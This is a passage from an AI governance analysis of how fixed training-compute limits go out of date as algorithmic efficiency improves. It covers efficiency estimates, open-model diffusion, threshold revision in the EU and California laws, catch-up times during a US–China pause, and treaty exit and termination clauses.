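Suppose a list permits any training run that uses less than a fixed amount of compute. The limit goes out of date as algorithmic efficiency improves, because the same AI capability then takes less compute to train. If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, a capability that needs an amount C of compute today will need C/g^t after t years.

The list's drafters would presumably set the compute limit well below what a dangerous capability needs. If that capability needs M times the permitted compute when the list takes effect, and the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, it will come within the limit after ln M / ln g years. With a limit of 10²⁵ operations, a capability that needs 10²⁶ and a threefold yearly gain, that takes ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1 years.

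According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests, including doctoral-level science questions. A limit on training compute that ruled out GPT-4.5 could therefore have permitted GPT-5.

### How fast efficiency improves

The standard estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. As *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports it, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of a little under three each year. The estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and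 leaves out the later stages that teach it to follow instructions and reason.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used newer data to put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale of capability. The researchers then looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta had used the same recipe at several sizes, so the differences showed how much extra compute improved capability. The researchers attributed the rest of the improvement over time to better methods. Their central estimate is a sixfold gain each year, but results from the three generations ranged from no gain to fiftyfold. The highest figures came from Llama 3.1, and the researchers say they are more suspicious of those.

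The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 and included the later stages of training. For each level of capability, the author fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median line gave a 16-fold gain each year, and an average using the author's own weights gave 60-fold. The author expected about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

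| Yearly gain in efficiency | Estimate | A tenfold margin lasts | A hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The lowest rate is probably too low for judging a compute limit because it covers only pretraining. Someone who trains below the limit may use every available technique, including training on a stronger model's answers. The highest rate is probably too high. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the tests, which makes small new models look better than they are, but agreed that threefold is too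 low.

Some estimates that include the later training stages are lower. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) measured progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete and estimated a gain of about 3.5 times a year, though part of the calculation uses only two families of models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates between three and four times a year, one of them a guess by Dario Amodei of Anthropic. A sensible range for planning might be 3 to 20 times a year, so a tenfold margin would last between nine months and two years.

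All these rates describe test scores, and nobody has measured how much compute it takes to train a model that could help cause a catastrophe. The margin M is therefore at least as uncertain as the rate g. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that nobody knows what capabilities a system will have before it is trained. A limit meant to leave a hundredfold margin could leave none.

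A compute limit would still slow progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. At a fixed amount of compute, better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Models trained at the limit would therefore take about two years, instead of one, to make a jump of that size.

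### Models that somebody has already trained

A list that also permits running published models could go out of date faster, because the developer does the training and everyone else only has to get the file. Barnett estimates that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialized chips, while a handful can run it. Anyone can download the best open models, whose files take up about one terabyte, less than many home computers can store.

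How soon a capability reaches that stage depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones. The gap between American and Chinese models is a rough guide, because two of the best open models come from the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead. If the two companies keep publishing their best work, a capability that only a few American companies have today could be available to anyone within a year. This estimate compares countries, so open models in general could trail by more or less than seven months.

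Limiting the list to models that existed on a certain date would only partly prevent this. Some models do better when they run longer on a problem, so an old model can gain ability without new training. Barnett treats this as one way a limit on training could fail. A model that becomes dangerous only with a great deal of extra computing would need a large data center, where inspectors could look for it.

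### Reasons a limit might last longer

The measured rates come from years in which developers kept buying more compute, and some of the improvement may depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older kind of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and changed the balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Both changes help more in larger training runs. If later improvements are similar, developers who stay below a limit will gain less from them, and the limit will last longer.

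This is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations, but the evidence for it is partly extrapolated and predates recent models that reason step by step. The argument also works best if the limit applies to everyone. If small runs are exempt and large ones continue under supervision, the largest laboratories will keep finding better methods, and some of these will reach people who train below the limit.

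Another argument is that leading AI work is expensive and concentrated. Barnett notes that most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centers, that a small number of factories make nearly all the best chips, and that few researchers can advance the frontier. A government that wanted to lower the limit would therefore have few companies to deal with. But as efficiency improves, dangerous training moves to smaller groups of chips that nobody monitors, and Barnett thinks control through compute would become infeasible if one consumer graphics card were enough for such training. Concentration therefore helps governments enforce the existing limit but does not keep work below it harmless.

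Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse because published methods, like the skills of centrifuge engineers, stay known. The spread of chips is easier to reverse, though still difficult, because a government can find and move them.

A list could avoid going out of date in this way by limiting tested capability instead of compute. It might permit any model that can neither copy itself to other computers nor carry out cyberattacks above a certain level. Better methods would not make this rule obsolete, because it would exclude any model with either ability, whatever its size. Finke considers such limits possible but points out that nobody has yet defined levels of capability that a determined developer could not get around.

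Capability tests also come after training, so a model that fails already exists, and Barnett thinks nobody could prove to another government that every copy had been deleted. The tests are therefore better suited to deciding whether to release a model than whether to train it. Developers can estimate compute before training, so a practical rule would probably use compute to decide which models need testing and the test results to decide what happens next.

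### Revision clauses in current laws

Existing laws use compute in roughly this way. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also apply these duties to a model below that threshold on other grounds. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary, for example because algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a change within three months.

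California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including the compute used to modify it after its first training. The state's technology department must recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition, but the legislature would have to make any change.

Both laws provide for revisiting their thresholds, but the European clause has no timetable and the Californian one produces only advice, so either threshold could stay where it is for years. A developer below the threshold escapes most of the duties, so the threshold works much like a safe list, even though neither law bans anything below it or declares it safe.

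According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold each year. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models, including ones that have become ordinary, and their developers will press lawmakers to raise it. Gains in efficiency, however, are a reason to lower it.

Quick revision matters more for AI rules than it did for nuclear rules, which governments took one to six years to revise after a public shock. If efficiency improved sixfold each year, a given capability would need a sixth of the compute after one year and less than 1/40,000 after six.

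### Decay during an agreed pause

If the United States and China both stopped work on stronger models, efficiency should improve more slowly. But the follower in Gan's example, which starts six months behind, would need less and less time to catch up as both countries installed more chips. The table shows how long catching up would take if the follower secretly broke the agreement in a given month while the leader stayed paused.

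| Month of the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up | Average time in which inspectors must be able to find a secret program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 27 months |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 22 months |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 15 months |

The gap in capability stays the same throughout. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the same researchers could work twice as fast after a year. The inspectors' times are longer than the catch-up times because, with the payoffs Gan chose, a 32 percent chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a government. A government that wanted to prevent a breakout rather than just deter it would need much faster inspectors.

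These figures depend on assumptions that nobody has tested. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time at the start come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan fitted the rest of the model to them. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months from the first day. If compute doubled every three months, the voluntary agreement would hold until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. Doubling the length of the period of rapid progress hardly changed the result, and the catch-up time after two years was still 5.8 months.

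The model assumes that a country loses its position as soon as a rival passes its paused models. But in Gan's own example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would still be first to reach AI that surpasses the best human experts, because it has far more compute. The model is therefore too pessimistic for countries that care mainly about who gets there first. It also assumes that no useful new methods appear during the pause, which could make it too optimistic. If safety researchers, universities or companies in other countries kept improving efficiency, a secret program could use their results, and the catch-up time would shrink faster than the table shows.

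Gan suggests inspection standards that tighten as the pause goes on, or an earlier date for restarting. An agreement that limited new chips as well as training might also last longer, because compute would grow more slowly. It would cost more, though, because the same chips run models for customers.

### How proposed agreements would change or end

An agreement needs procedures for changing the limit and for ending it. Finke examined eight treaties or groups of related treaties, on weapons, climate and the ozone layer, and found that none specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has done its job. Their termination clauses mostly deal with members that want to leave. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a close parallel to a compute limit because it restricted the size of warships not yet built. Several members broke its terms or its spirit, and Japan eventually gave notice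 to end it.

Finke compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute. A fixed end date is easy to verify but has little to do with whether AI has become safer. A set number of years without serious AI incidents is also easy to verify, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident on purpose, and a period without incidents under the limit is weak evidence about what would happen without it. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness is the most accurate condition but much harder to agree on.

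| Proposal | How the limit changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Finke | Members raise it in steps once they meet agreed conditions | After five years members agree on conditions, extend by two years or end the agreement |
| Barnett | Governments lower it as efficiency improves and restrict some research | Left open |
| Plan A | Both countries stay paused | On a set date, after five years |
| Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* | Frontier work stops | When the field has "justified confidence" that it can resume safely, perhaps after decades |

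Like the 1946 plan, Finke's proposal would create an organization to work out where the line should be, though members would have to approve its answer. This protects their sovereignty, but it also lets a member that wants the limit gone reject every proposal and wait. Barnett and Scher's condition is closer to what people worried about catastrophe want, but they do not turn it into a test that two rival governments could apply.

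Finke would let a member leave with four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far has taken about that long. This should give the other members time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement that had just acquired enough chips. The notice could be too short against a rival inside the agreement. Before the end of the third year in Gan's example, the time the follower needs to catch up falls to about four months. A follower that stopped complying on the day it gave notice could then catch up by the time its notice expired. The three months' notice in the Non-Proliferation Treaty has the same weakness.

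Finke explains how members would raise the limit but says little about lowering it, which is the larger gap in the proposal. Finke accepts that AI would keep improving under a compute limit. At a threefold yearly gain, members would have to cut the limit by a factor of 243 over five years to keep the same capability out of reach, and at sixfold by nearly 7,800. Cuts of that size would soon restrict the training runs of universities and small companies.

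Barnett would therefore restrict some research too, and thinks governments would need to if they wanted restraint to last more than a few months. Ideally, the restrictions would cover only work that makes AI more capable in general. To check compliance, Barnett suggests keeping track of researchers and interviewing them regularly, which is close to the monitoring of scientists that the 1946 board expected Americans to find obnoxious.
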